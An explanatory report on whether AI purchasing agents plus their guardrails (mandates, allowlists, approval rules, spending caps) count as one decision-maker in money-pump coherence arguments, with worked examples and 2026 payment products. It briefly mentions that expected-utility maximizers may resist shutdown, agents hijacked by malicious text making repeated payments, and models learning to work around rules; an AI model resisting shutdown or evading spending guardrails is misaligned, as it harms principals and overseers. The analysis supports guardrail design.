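# AI agents and their guardrails as one decision-maker in coherence arguments

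## Money pumps, coherence arguments and external rules

In decision theory and AI safety, a coherence argument uses the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause to predict how agents will behave. An agent whose preferences conflict can lose money through a series of trades, each of which it willingly accepts. Capable agents will avoid such losses, so they should end up choosing as though they maximized expected utility. Researchers who worry about advanced AI have relied on this argument because it lets them reason about systems that nobody has built yet. An expected-utility maximizer plausibly has reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, whatever its goals.

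The usual version concerns an agent acting alone. But for many AI agents that spend money, software outside the AI system checks each proposed payment against a spending limit or a list of permitted sellers, or holds the payment until a person agrees. The *model* is the AI system that proposes actions, considered without the rules around it. A *guardrail* is a rule that operates outside the model and blocks, limits or changes those actions. The *composite* is the model plus its guardrails, viewed as one source of executed actions. A coherence argument may reach a different conclusion about the model than about the composite.

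### Preferences and expected utility

Decision theorists describe an agent by its preferences, meaning which of two options it would rather have. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a paper on the values of large language models, gives two basic conditions for preferences. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if the agent prefers x to z whenever it prefers x to y and y to z. If preferences meet both conditions, each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Under these two conditions alone, only the order of the numbers matters.

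Risk makes the size of the numbers matter too. A prospect, or lottery, is a probability distribution over outcomes, and its expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o), summing over the outcomes o.

A coin flip between outcomes worth 10 and 0 has an expected utility of 5, so a maximizer chooses it over a sure 4 but not over a sure 6.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) lists four axioms that together entail this way of choosing, at least for prospects with finitely many outcomes. They are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefer a gamble on X to the same gamble with Y substituted for X. Continuity requires that, if the agent ranks Y between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse, so no outcome is so good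 or so bad that the slightest chance of it settles every choice. An agent is *coherent*, in the strict sense, when its choices satisfy all four axioms.

### The A, B, C cycle

Suppose an agent is choosing among three pairs of headphones, A, B and C, that cost the same. It prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. This is a preference cycle, a pattern of strict preferences that returns to its start. A sensible-looking rule can produce one. Suppose the agent compares headphones on sound, battery life and comfort, and prefers whichever pair wins on two of the three. From best to worst, the order is C, B, A on sound, B, A, C on battery life, and A, C, B on comfort. Then B beats A on sound and battery life, C beats B on sound and comfort, and A beats C on battery life and comfort. Gustafsson credits a similar example to a 1954 paper by Kenneth May. The cycle here is an assumption, and how often real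 models choose in circles is an empirical question.

Now suppose the agent owns A and a shop charges $1 for each exchange, less than the agent thinks any of the improvements is worth. The agent pays $1 to swap A for B, $1 to swap B for C, and $1 to swap C for A. It owns A again but has $3 less, and the shop can repeat the cycle.

A money pump is a series of trades like this one, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. An agent that makes these trades follows a dominated strategy, which means that some other available plan is never worse and sometimes better by the agent's own preferences. Here, that plan was to decline every trade and keep both A and the $3. The idea goes back to 1955. In Gustafsson's retelling of the original, a newly hired professor is offered three contracts, slips a dean $20 three times, each time to swap his contract for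 one he prefers, and ends with the contract he began with.

### From money pumps to expected utility

Writers on AI safety have generalized from the cycle to every departure from expected utility theory:

1. Inconsistent agents, meaning those whose choices do not fit expected utility theory, are exploitable. They are liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable agents avoid exploitation.
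3. So sufficiently capable agents maximize expected utility, or at least choose as if they did.

Harris's *Summary: Will AI avoid exploitation?*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, also includes a claim that any forecast needs, namely that we can predict what expected-utility maximizers will do.

Coherence arguments rely mainly on the claim that inconsistent agents are exploitable, which people often present as a theorem. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the mathematical results that AI safety writers had cited for this claim and concluded that none of them establishes it. The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that an agent's preferences satisfy its four axioms if and only if an expected-utility function can represent them. The theorem doesn't involve trades or losses. Dutch book arguments do involve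 guaranteed losses from bets, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to establishing the claim, since under it a policy avoids domination only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But it covers only agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, which is a large part of what the coherence argument was supposed to prove.

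Thornley challenges completeness more than any other axiom. An agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Adding a small bonus to one option can distinguish this lack of preference from indifference. If an agent is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to either pot makes the agent prefer it. But if an agent cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, it may well remain unable to rank them when a dollar is added to the egg.

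Such an agent might end up a dollar worse off by trading the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it does not prefer what it gives up in either trade. But its preferences do not require it to make both trades, and it can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg, it refuses the egg minus a dollar. The agent then avoids the dominated strategy without acting against any of its preferences, even though it still does not maximize expected utility.

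Much of the discussion under Thornley's essay was about terminology. The main reply was that the cited theorems are real and plainly bear on coherence, and that completeness is a reasonable assumption. One commenter challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system that lacks complete preferences. Thornley answered that, whatever the theorems are called, none of them shows that every non-maximizer is exploitable. Another commenter pointed out that ranking every pair of options may take far more thought than it is worth. An agent that fills the gaps arbitrarily may end up with intransitive preferences, which would expose it to the money pumps it was trying to avoid.

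Gustafsson, writing in the same comments, raised a more substantial objection. Thornley's policy makes a choice depend on an option that is no longer available, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice because, once the egg is gone, the fact that the agent could have kept it is no reason to refuse anything. Thornley was prepared to grant this, but answered that Gustafsson is concerned with what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about what machines will do, and a machine can follow the policy whether or not it has a good reason to. That answer looks right for prediction, because one workable way to avoid losses without maximizing expected utility is enough to defeat the inference.

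The forum post *Let's look for coherence theorems* reaches a similar conclusion with an agent that can compare any two outcomes. The agent may pass, for a neutral result, or play by naming a whole number. If the number matches a hidden one, the result is bad; otherwise it is good. Passing is not dominated, because any number might be the hidden one. But passing does not maximize expected utility under any assignment of probabilities that gives every number some chance of being the hidden one. With infinitely many numbers, some must have a probability so small that naming one of them is worth the risk, however bad the bad result. The example is sound but narrow, because it needs an infinite list of numbers. With a finite list, a strong enough aversion to the bad result would make passing maximize expected utility, and an agent buying headphones chooses from a finite list.

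The general claim therefore has gaps, mostly concerning completeness. But with cyclic preferences like the headphone buyer's, Thornley's policy would protect the agent only by making it refuse a trade it prefers. Once the buyer has traded A for B, the policy forbids trading B for C because the buyer prefers A to C, even though it also prefers C to B.

### Can foresight stop the pump?

The standard objection to money pumps is that an agent with any foresight would see the loss coming. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, illustrates this with Jones, a customer whose preferences among ice cream flavors are cyclic. If the seller announces all the swaps beforehand, Jones can work out that she will end up with her original pint of vanilla and less money, and refuse to start. Gustafsson accepts that a money pump is compelling only if the agent knows the whole scheme in advance, since losing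 to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality.

With that knowledge, the headphone buyer can reason backward from the last exchange. At the third exchange, it would hold C and would pay $1 for A. At the second, it would hold B, and accepting would lead to having A and being out $3 in total. It would decline, because it prefers to keep B and be out only $1. At the first exchange, it is therefore choosing between B for $1 and A for nothing, and it prefers B at that price. It makes that one exchange and stops. Nobody has exploited it, since it paid $1 for something it likes better.

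The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz repaired the pump by making the seller persistent. The seller makes exactly three offers, each time charging $1 to swap the agent's pair for the one it prefers to that pair. Refusing an offer no longer helps the agent, because the same offer comes back. The agent always accepts the last offer. If it holds B at the second offer, accepting leads to A at a total cost of $3 and declining leads to C at a total cost of $2. A is worth the extra dollar to it, so it accepts. If it declined the first offer and still holds A, accepting the second leads to C for $2 and declining leads to B for $1, and again it accepts. The first offer is therefore a choice between A for $3 and C for $2. The agent chooses A, knowingly paying $3 to end up with the pair it started with.

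This reasoning has a weakness. To work out what would happen if it declined the first offer, the agent must assume that it would still choose rationally afterwards, even though the same reasoning implies that declining was a mistake. Rabinowicz believed that this problem arose only at the final offer, where it would be harmless, but Dougherty showed that it already arises at the second.

Gustafsson's answer is the Upfront Money Pump, which he and Rabinowicz devised. With the letters rearranged to fit the headphones, the agent owns A and knows that the following offers await it:

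1. Pay $1 and keep A, and the offers stop.
2. If it declines, it may swap A for C at no charge, and the offers stop.
3. If it declines again, it may swap A for B at no charge.

The agent could keep A for nothing by declining all three offers. But at the third offer it would take B. Knowing this, at the second offer it is choosing between C and B, and it would take C. At the first offer it is therefore choosing between A minus $1 and C, and it prefers A even at that price. So it pays $1 for headphones it already owned. Each choice that this backward reasoning recommends ends the dealing, so the agent never has to rely on itself to choose sensibly after a mistake. If the cycle persists despite small changes in money, further rounds can raise the loss above $1,000,000.

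Dougherty drops backward induction. In his version, Jones owns a pint of each flavor, so she prefers to make each swap whatever she does about the others. She makes all three swaps and ends up with the same three pints and less money. Dougherty notes that this works only if her tastes don't change with the number of pints she holds and her decisions are causally independent. If declining the first swap caused her to decline the rest, and accepting it caused her to accept them, she would do better to decline the first.

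Gustafsson's defense holds up well as an argument about rationality, but it bears less directly on actual losses, as his exchange with the philosopher Arif Ahmed shows. Ahmed's cyclic agent regulates itself by avoiding, where it can, any choice that might lead to a result it would have rejected in a direct comparison of all the available plans. It declines the upfront offer, because keeping A for nothing is plainly better than paying $1 for it. Gustafsson replies that the backward reasoning still shows the agent's preferences to be irrational. Ahmed responds that the agent avoids exploitation all the same, which Gustafsson sets aside as irrelevant to his question. But avoiding exploitation is highly relevant to anyone whose money the agent is spending, and a rule that keeps an agent away from bad sequences of trades need not be part of the agent.

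### Mandates, allowlists and approval rules

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to buy her headphones. She is its *principal*, the person or firm that the agent acts for and whose money it spends. She sets up three guardrails.

A *mandate* is a recorded authorization that fixes what an agent may buy, for how much and until when. Her mandate covers one pair of headphones, at no more than $90 in total, until Friday. An *allowlist* permits a fixed list of items, sellers or trades and blocks everything else. Her allowlist names two shops. An *approval rule* requires a person or a second system to accept a proposed action before it takes effect. Her approval rule sends a request to her phone before any money moves.

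The model first proposes a $120 pair, and the mandate blocks it. It then proposes a $70 pair from an unfamiliar seller, and the allowlist blocks that. Next it proposes pair A, which costs $80 and comes from one of the listed shops. This proposal passes both checks and waits until she taps "accept". Nothing in this process changes the model's preferences. The outcome depends on a price, a date, a seller's name and her answer.

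The shop now offers its $1 exchanges, and the model's cyclic preferences favor each one. Whether the money pump works depends on details unrelated to the headphones: whether the mandate covers exchange fees, whether the allowlist includes exchanges as well as purchases, and whether she remembers, when the third request reaches her phone, that she started with A.

The first question is whether anyone could still money-pump the composite, that is, lead it through trades that leave the principal with less than she could have kept for free. Checking the model alone for cyclic preferences does not settle this, because the rules may block the trades that would exploit a cycle, and they may also create cycles of their own.

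A safe composite may reveal little about the model inside it. In the coherence argument, avoiding losses is a sign of orderly preferences. But when guardrails prevent the losses, the model may stay as inconsistent as it was, and coherence pressure, the incentive to remove inconsistencies because they cause losses, may fall on the people who write the rules. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey meant to draw mathematicians into the field, asks what an agent's goals and beliefs are and how much of them one can recover from its behavior. Guardrails make that recovery harder because the recorded purchases are the composite's. A model with cyclic preferences and a strict approver may produce the same purchases as a model without cyclic preferences.

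## Which system is the decision-maker, and whose loss counts

Whether guardrails protect the headphone buyer depends on what we count as the buyer and whose preferences we use to measure the loss.

### Proposed and executed actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. The standard description of such a system has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward for each action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Normally, the action the policy selects is the one that occurs. Langlois and Everitt add a function that takes the policy and the state and returns the probabilities of the actions that occur. They call the original policy "virtual" and the resulting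 one "empirical". This report calls them the *proposed policy*, which is what the model would do, and the *executed policy*, which is what happens after the guardrails have acted. The composite is whatever produces the executed policy.

Their simplest case is a constraint that permits only some actions in each state:

executed(a | s) = proposed(a | s) / Z(s) if action a is permitted in state s, and 0 otherwise.

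Z(s) is the total probability that the model assigns to the permitted actions in state s. Blocked actions get probability zero, and dividing by Z(s) scales up the other probabilities so that they sum to 1.

Suppose the model holds headphones C and gives a probability of 60% to swapping them for A, 30% to buying a $20 case and 10% to doing nothing. If a guardrail blocks the swap, the permitted actions have a total probability Z of 0.4, so the model buys the case with probability 75% and does nothing with probability 25%. This is equivalent to redrawing until the model proposes something permitted. A payment system could instead reject the swap and leave everything as it was, which would keep the probability of buying the case at 30%. With the same ban and the same proposals, the principal's expected spending is $15 under redrawing and $6 under rejection. What happens after a block is therefore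 part of the guardrail. If the model gives all its probability to the blocked swap, Z is zero and the formula is undefined, so the system needs a default. Here, the default is that the buyer keeps what it holds.

The general function covers other guardrails too. A state can include the date and the amount already spent, which is enough to represent a mandate. If the model proposes a purchase half the time and an approver accepts 80% of such requests, the purchase happens 40% of the time. Langlois and Everitt also allow for a supervisor who inspects a neural network's internal activity before letting it proceed. Whether a model trained under such rules learns to work around them depends on the learning algorithm.

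They also prove that a modified policy earns the same expected reward as an unmodified agent that chooses the executed actions itself. Only executed actions affect the world, so as far as consequences go, we may treat the model and its guardrails as a single agent. But we may also treat the model alone as the agent and the guardrails as part of its environment, and writers disagree about which description is right for a budget limit in particular.

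Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the line between an agent and the world always depends on a choice by the observer. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adjusts its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these conditions holds only relative to some prior commitment. For the boundary, they use Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which we could count as part of the person or as part of the world. Moving the line can change even the optimal policy.

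*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. The objection is serious if the aim is to find out which things really are agents. It matters less for money pumps, because once someone has chosen a boundary and a measure of loss, it is a question of fact whether a trader can exploit the system inside that boundary.

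### What an outside trader can exploit

One natural boundary for the decision-maker includes everyone whose agreement a trader needs and whose money the trader can take. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, apply this idea to games, in which each player's payoff depends on what all the players choose. They imagine an outside observer who bets against the players. When a player chooses one strategy over another, Nau and McCardle treat the player as having accepted a bet that pays the difference between the two payoffs. The observer treats each bet as accepted by the group, whichever player accepted it. An outcome of the game is *jointly coherent* if no combination of these bets would earn her money at that outcome without risking a loss at another.

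One of their examples shows how a group can be exploitable even though each member has a defensible reason for its choice. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Top is the row player's best choice against Right, which is the column player's best choice against Bottom, which is best against Left, which is best against Top. Each of these four choices therefore makes sense for a player who expects to outguess the other. Suppose the observer bets against all four, comparing each with that player's two alternatives. At Top and Left, the row player gets 0 and would have had 5 or 7 from the other rows, so he owes the observer 12. The column player gets 7 and would have had 5 or 0 from the other columns, so the observer owes him 9 and keeps 3. She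 also wins 3 at the other three corners and 1 if exactly one player chooses the middle option, and she breaks even if both do. Middle and Center is the only jointly coherent outcome.

Nau and McCardle's main theorem is that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if it has a positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of strategies from a known distribution and tells each player only their own part, and no player expects to gain by doing something else. The theorem extends a result by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who showed that a person avoids sure losses from bets only if some probability distribution makes every accepted bet look acceptable. A group that avoids sure losses behaves as if its members shared one such distribution.

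But the members do not need to share a goal. Each player keeps their own payoffs, and the theorem does not combine them into one utility function. A composite could therefore be impossible for an outsider to exploit even if it does not act like a single expected-utility maximizer. Nau and McCardle also do not assume that players can rank every pair of gambles, so their result does not support completeness, the axiom that Thornley disputes.

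Joint coherence also doesn't mean that the group does well. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only jointly coherent outcome. No outsider can profit from it, but both players would have been better off if they had both cooperated.

The prisoners have conflicting goals, but Rabinowicz tried to devise bets that would exploit a group whose members share their goals and prior beliefs, receive different information, and decide independently. Real composites are in much the same position as this group, whether or not ideal reasoners can be exploited this way. For example, the model may read whole product pages while the approver sees only a price and a seller's name on her phone.

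The theorem does not apply to a model behind a fixed spending cap, since a cap has no payoffs. But the observer's point of view still applies. It makes no difference to a shop selling exchanges whether a payment went through because the model proposed it or because a tired approver tapped "accept", since the money comes out of the same account.

### What would adapt if its actions had different effects

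Identifying whose money is at stake does not establish which system makes the decisions. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experimental test for this. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if it learned that its actions had different effects. The experimenter therefore changes what the actions do, makes sure the system can learn of the change, and observes whether its behavior changes too.

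In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It reaches the square it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore finds the cheese 70% of the time if it heads right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% of the time if it heads left. If the ice becomes so slick that the mouse slips three times in four, and the mouse knows this, it will head left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

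In borderline cases, whether a system counts as an agent depends on whether we include the process that made it. Suppose a heater starts cooling the room instead of warming it. The thermostat will not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not, because the policy is frozen after training.

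Suppose the headphone shop changes its terms so that every exchange also signs the customer up for a $5 monthly plan. A $90 cap still blocks the same payments as before, so the cap fails the test. The woman who set it passes if she learns about the plan and takes the shop off her allowlist. The cap and the woman together pass for the same reason as the thermostat and its designers.

The model is harder to classify. If only retraining could change its behavior, it fails the test. But Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a person, in ordinary language, that an action now has different consequences. A language model with frozen weights may also behave differently after reading about the monthly plan. If so, it passes, and any adapting the composite does between rule changes comes from the model.

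The paper also considers Langlois and Everitt's setting, in which a human can override the system's choices. Kenton and colleagues treat those choices as an agent's decisions and the possible override as a chance event, which puts the guardrail outside the agent. But when a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, their procedure assigns all the decisions to one agent. They regard this as a mistake that arises because shared goals violate one of the procedure's assumptions. Even if we accepted the merger, it would help little when a model and an approver have different goals.

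The procedure has two further limits. The proof that it correctly identifies agents assumes that every agent maximizes expected utility, so it does not cover a model with cyclic preferences. The informal definition still applies to such a model, but it cannot establish whether the model is coherent. The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes. If a decision is missing, the procedure labels its immediate effects as decisions instead. A payment log that lists purchases but omits the model's proposals has this gap, so an analyst working from it would take the purchases to be the decisions and the composite to be the decision-maker. Adding the proposals would reveal the model's choices.

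### Guardrails as part of the will

*Procrastination and the Extended Will* (Heath and Anderson 2009) offers a reason to count external rules as part of the decision-maker. Experiments show people choosing inconsistently in many ways, yet most people manage their lives reasonably well. Heath and Anderson explain this by arguing that people rely on their surroundings for much of the work. For example, most of us cannot multiply 43 by 87 in our heads because we cannot remember all the intermediate results, but we can do it easily with pencil and paper. Some philosophers of mind conclude that the paper is then part of the thinking.

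Heath and Anderson similarly argue that what looks like willpower is often the result of arranging things so that one does not need it. People install software that locks them out of the web, or leave the grocery shopping to whichever partner is less likely to buy junk food. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast. Many of the most effective supports are ones people did not build for themselves, such as early closing times in British pubs. If supports can count even when the person did not choose them, it may not matter that the model did not choose its mandate.

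By analogy, a model with cyclic preferences and a mandate that stops it would together form a single buyer with self-control, but the analogy is imperfect. Heath and Anderson treat regret as the mark of failed self-control. Someone who leaves the dishes in the sink meant to wash them and later wishes she had, so a support that got her to wash them would serve a lasting preference of hers. The cyclic model has a lasting preference for keeping its money, and a rule that prevents a full circle of trades serves that preference. But it has no lasting preference among the headphones, and wherever a rule stops it, it would rather have another pair.

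*Mental Muscles and the Extended Will* (Vierkant, 2014) discusses the philosopher Fabio Paglieri's objection that willpower and external props are different means of achieving self-control. Willpower takes effort, can improve with training and leaves a person in control throughout. Once tied to the mast, Odysseus makes no effort and has no control, and can only hope that the ship doesn't sink. A $90 cap is similarly inflexible, since it would block a $91 pair that the principal would have been delighted to get.

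Vierkant agrees that this objection defeats Heath and Anderson's argument, but he defends the extended will differently. He adopts the philosopher Richard Holton's view that using willpower means deliberately keeping oneself from reopening a settled question. On this view, willpower also involves tying and being tied. A person judges what would be best and then acts to stop later judgments from overturning that one, whether by refusing to think about the cake or by locking the fridge and giving a friend the key. External ties are not always less flexible, since the person can phone the friend and ask for the key.

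Vierkant's argument seems right about people, but it does not show that the model and its cap form a single will. In the headphone case, the woman judged that $90 was enough and set the cap to enforce that judgment. The cap therefore extends her will and constrains the model. The case would be different if the model had predicted that it would trade in circles and had requested the cap itself.

### Banning one trade

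Choosing one of these boundaries does not settle how to measure a loss. Suppose the only guardrail is a ban on exchanging C for A. The model has the same cyclic preferences as before, starts with A and does not look ahead, and each exchange again costs $1. The model swaps A for B and B for C, paying $2 in total, then proposes to swap C for A. The guardrail blocks that exchange, so the composite keeps C, and the shop earns nothing more however often it repeats the offer.

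This is a loss by the model's own preferences, because it prefers A to C and could have kept both A and the $2. The ban leaves it worse off than one full circle would have. It proposed the last swap because it would rather have A and be out $3 than have C and be out $2. Suppose it would pay up to $5 to get from C to A, however much it had already spent. Then having C and being out $2 is as bad, by its preferences, as having A and being out $7. Each full circle costs $3, so the ban benefits the model only if the shop would otherwise have taken it through at least three circles.

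The principal may judge the outcome differently, depending on her own tastes. If she likes the three pairs equally, she has lost $2. If C is worth $10 more to her than A, she has gained $8, and if A is worth $10 more than C, she has lost $12. Without the ban, every full circle costs her $3 whatever her tastes, since she ends up with A again.

A third standard uses only the preferences that the executed trades reveal. The composite paid $1 to move from A to B, paid another $1 to move from B to C, and kept C. These trades fit a ranking of C over B over A, with each step worth more than $1. By that ranking, the composite got the best of the three and paid less than the improvement was worth.

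| Whose preferences measure the loss | No ban, one circle: A, with $3 spent | C-to-A swap banned: C, with $2 spent |
|---|---|---|
| The model's | Loss | Loss, and a worse one |
| The principal's, if she likes all three equally | $3 loss | $2 loss |
| The principal's, if C is worth $10 more than A | $3 loss | $8 gain |
| Those revealed by the executed trades | Loss | No loss |

The principal's own preferences are the right measure of whether the guardrails protect her, because the money is hers. They may not give a single figure for her loss, since they could be cyclic too. The model's preferences matter for predicting what it will propose next.

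They also determine how the model would respond if it knew about the ban and could look ahead. Suppose that refusing an offer ends the trading. If the model held B, it would still pay for C and then be stuck with C. So at the first exchange it is choosing between C for $2 and A for nothing, and it keeps A. Without the ban, the same foresight led it to pay $1 and stop at B. The ban therefore saves it $1 without blocking any proposal.

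The executed trades are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are a very lenient measure of loss. Heath and Anderson point out that if we put no limits on what an agent might prefer, we can make any action rational by supposing that the agent preferred it. Abel and colleagues make a similar point about goals. We can describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° as having that goal, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior. Even a circle of trades is no loss to a buyer who enjoys making exchanges, so executed trades can show a loss only after someone has decided that headphones and money are all that matter.

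Even then, the result depends on which offers the shop made. Suppose it had begun by offering to swap A directly for C for $1. The model prefers A, so it would have declined. A buyer that ranked C over B over A, with each step worth more than $1, would have accepted. The composite therefore pays to move from A to B and from B to C, but will not move between A and C in either direction. The ban removes the cycle, so the shop cannot lead the composite through the same trades repeatedly. But the composite is still incoherent, because its choices are not transitive and no utility function over headphones and money fits them.

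## Spending caps and mandates: limiting the loss without removing the cycle

The principal would have to discover that her model trades in circles before she could ban the swap from C to A. She can set a spending limit without knowing this, because the limit depends only on amounts, dates and sellers. Most of the rules that companies offered for AI agents in 2026 were limits of this kind.

### Mandates and agent cards in late 2026

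Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for payments that AI agents make. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides authorization into a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent buys, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how it pays. Either mandate can be open or closed. In AP2's overview, an open mandate records the user's constraints before there is a specific cart to approve, while a closed mandate authorizes one finalized purchase. The mandates can later serve as evidence in a dispute.

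Open mandates matter most for money pumps because they let an agent buy while nobody is watching. According to the payments company Eco, the user signs open mandates in advance, and the agent signs closed mandates once it has found something to buy. The user can restrict the sellers, the items, the total budget, and the size, dates and frequency of payments. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that gives the agent time to finish its task.

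Company cards for agents work similarly. Mercury, a financial services company for businesses, launched its Agent Cards in August 2026. *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a person creates the card and the company sets its budget, sellers and spending categories. The agent can then buy without asking anyone. Mercury automatically declines any payment outside the rules, and the agent cannot raise its own limit. Ramp, another card company, issues similar cards through Visa. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October the payments processor FIS recommended agent cards with spending limits, seller allowlists and automatic expiry. It also describes how developers place such checks outside the model's reasoning, so that the system sends a payment request only if the check passes.

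Some products kept a person involved. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November, requires the user to approve every purchase. Walmart announced its customers would be able to require approval or set a hard spending cap. But the industry was preparing for agents with more freedom. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of coding agents that could eventually buy computing services for themselves within limits the user sets.

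All these limits still allow bad purchases. An agent can book a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date and stay within its budget, as Umoh points out in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* The limits can also block good purchases. If a company has approved a renewal with a named supplier, the approval doesn't cover a cheaper quote from another seller, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) notes.

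The same article describes cards that range from a single transaction to a recurring budget. A single-transaction card prevents a money pump because the agent can make only one purchase. With a recurring budget, a money pump is still possible, and how far it can go depends on what the cap counts.

### The cycle under three caps

Suppose the headphone shop replaces its $1 exchange fee with two payments. At each swap, the shop pays the agent $40 for the pair it holds, then charges it $41 for the next pair. The agent starts with A, has the same cyclic preferences as before, and does not look ahead, so it accepts every swap and loses $1 each time.

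A limit of $50 per purchase never blocks a purchase, because none costs more than $41. The agent can keep swapping until the account is empty, which takes 500 swaps if it starts with $500. Cross warns that an agent hijacked by an attacker's malicious text could similarly make one payment after another before anybody noticed.

A $100 cap on net loss (purchases minus sales) allows 100 swaps. The agent goes around the cycle 33 times, makes one more swap, and ends up holding B with $100 less.

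A $100 cap on gross purchases does not count the money that comes back from sales. Two purchases use up $82, and a third would bring the total to $123, so the agent stops with C and has lost only $2. But the cap also blocks useful trades. If the agent buys an $80 pair, returns it as faulty for a full refund and tries to buy a replacement at the same price, the cap blocks the replacement because gross purchases would reach $160, even though the principal's net spending would be only $80. The pump also uses up budget that the principal needs for other things. After two swaps, only $18 remains under the cap, which is not enough for a $20 case.

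The small loss under the gross cap depends on the shop's prices. If the shop sells each item for p dollars and buys it back for s dollars less, a gross cap of G dollars allows this loss:

loss = s × (G / p, rounded down to a whole number).

If the shop sells cables for $5 and buys them back for $4, the $100 cap allows 20 swaps and a $20 loss. If the agent would pay up to $5 for each improvement in headphones, the shop could buy back each pair for $36, and two swaps would cost $10. If the shop went back to charging a $1 fee per exchange, only the fees would count toward the gross cap, which would then allow 100 swaps and a $100 loss, although the agent would be making the same trades at the same net cost per swap. A shop that knows how spending is counted can choose whichever form of trade suits it, so the cap guarantees only that the agent will lose no more than $100.

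Renewing the budget every month removes even that limit:

| Rule | Swaps | Money lost | Pair held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 per purchase, $500 in the account | 500 | $500 | C |
| $100 net loss, once | 100 | $100 | B |
| $100 gross purchases, once | 2 | $2 | C |
| $100 net loss, renewed monthly for a year | 1,200 | $1,200 | A |
| $100 gross purchases, renewed monthly for a year | 24 | $24 | A |

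If the gross cap renews each month, the principal's loss is no longer limited to a single $2. She loses $2 every month for as long as the card is active, an amount small enough for her to overlook on a statement.

These figures would change if the model could look ahead. Suppose refusing an offer ends the trading, and the model knows how many swaps the cap still allows. Reasoning back from the last swap, it accepts an offer only when an odd number of swaps remain. If it accepted with an even number left, it would accept the next offer too and end up two steps around the cycle, with a pair it likes less than the one it has. Both of the one-time $100 caps allow an even number of swaps, so this model would keep A and lose nothing. If the cap on net loss were $101, it would pay $1 for B and stop. A budget that renews indefinitely has no last swap, so the model couldn't reason back from one.

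A cap can limit an agent's loss without preventing a *sure loss*, which is a loss that a trader can guarantee through trades the agent accepts. Under the one-time gross cap, the agent stops at C after paying $2, and whether that is a loss depends on whose preferences measure it. Under the monthly budget, the agent stops at C only until the budget renews. Its first swap in the second month takes it back to A, so it has what it started with and $3 less. That is a loss by the model's preferences, the principal's and those that the trades reveal.

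### Why measures of incoherence divide by the stakes

A smaller cap means a smaller loss, but it doesn't make the agent more consistent, so the size of the loss alone doesn't measure inconsistency. Statisticians ran into the same problem when they tried to measure how incoherent a set of betting prices is. De Finetti's criterion classifies prices as incoherent if someone can combine bets at those prices to guarantee a profit, but it doesn't measure the degree of incoherence. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) sought such a measure in *Measures of incoherence*.

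In one of their examples, a bookie will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if some event happens, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. If a gambler sells him one of each, the bookie pays $1.20, collects $1 and loses 20 cents whatever happens. If the gambler sells him ten of each, the bookie loses $2, but he is no more inconsistent, because his prices are the same and only the size of the bet has changed.

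Schervish and colleagues therefore divide the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets and look for the combination of bets that makes the result largest:

rate of incoherence = maximum of (guaranteed loss / size of the bets).

We can measure size in several reasonable ways. The two tickets have a total face value of $2, which gives a rate of 10%. The bookie could lose at most 60 cents on each ticket taken separately, or $1.20 in all, which gives about 17%. The gambler could lose at most 40 cents on each, or 80 cents in all, which gives 25%. Whichever measure we choose, doubling every bet doubles both the loss and the size, so the rate stays the same.

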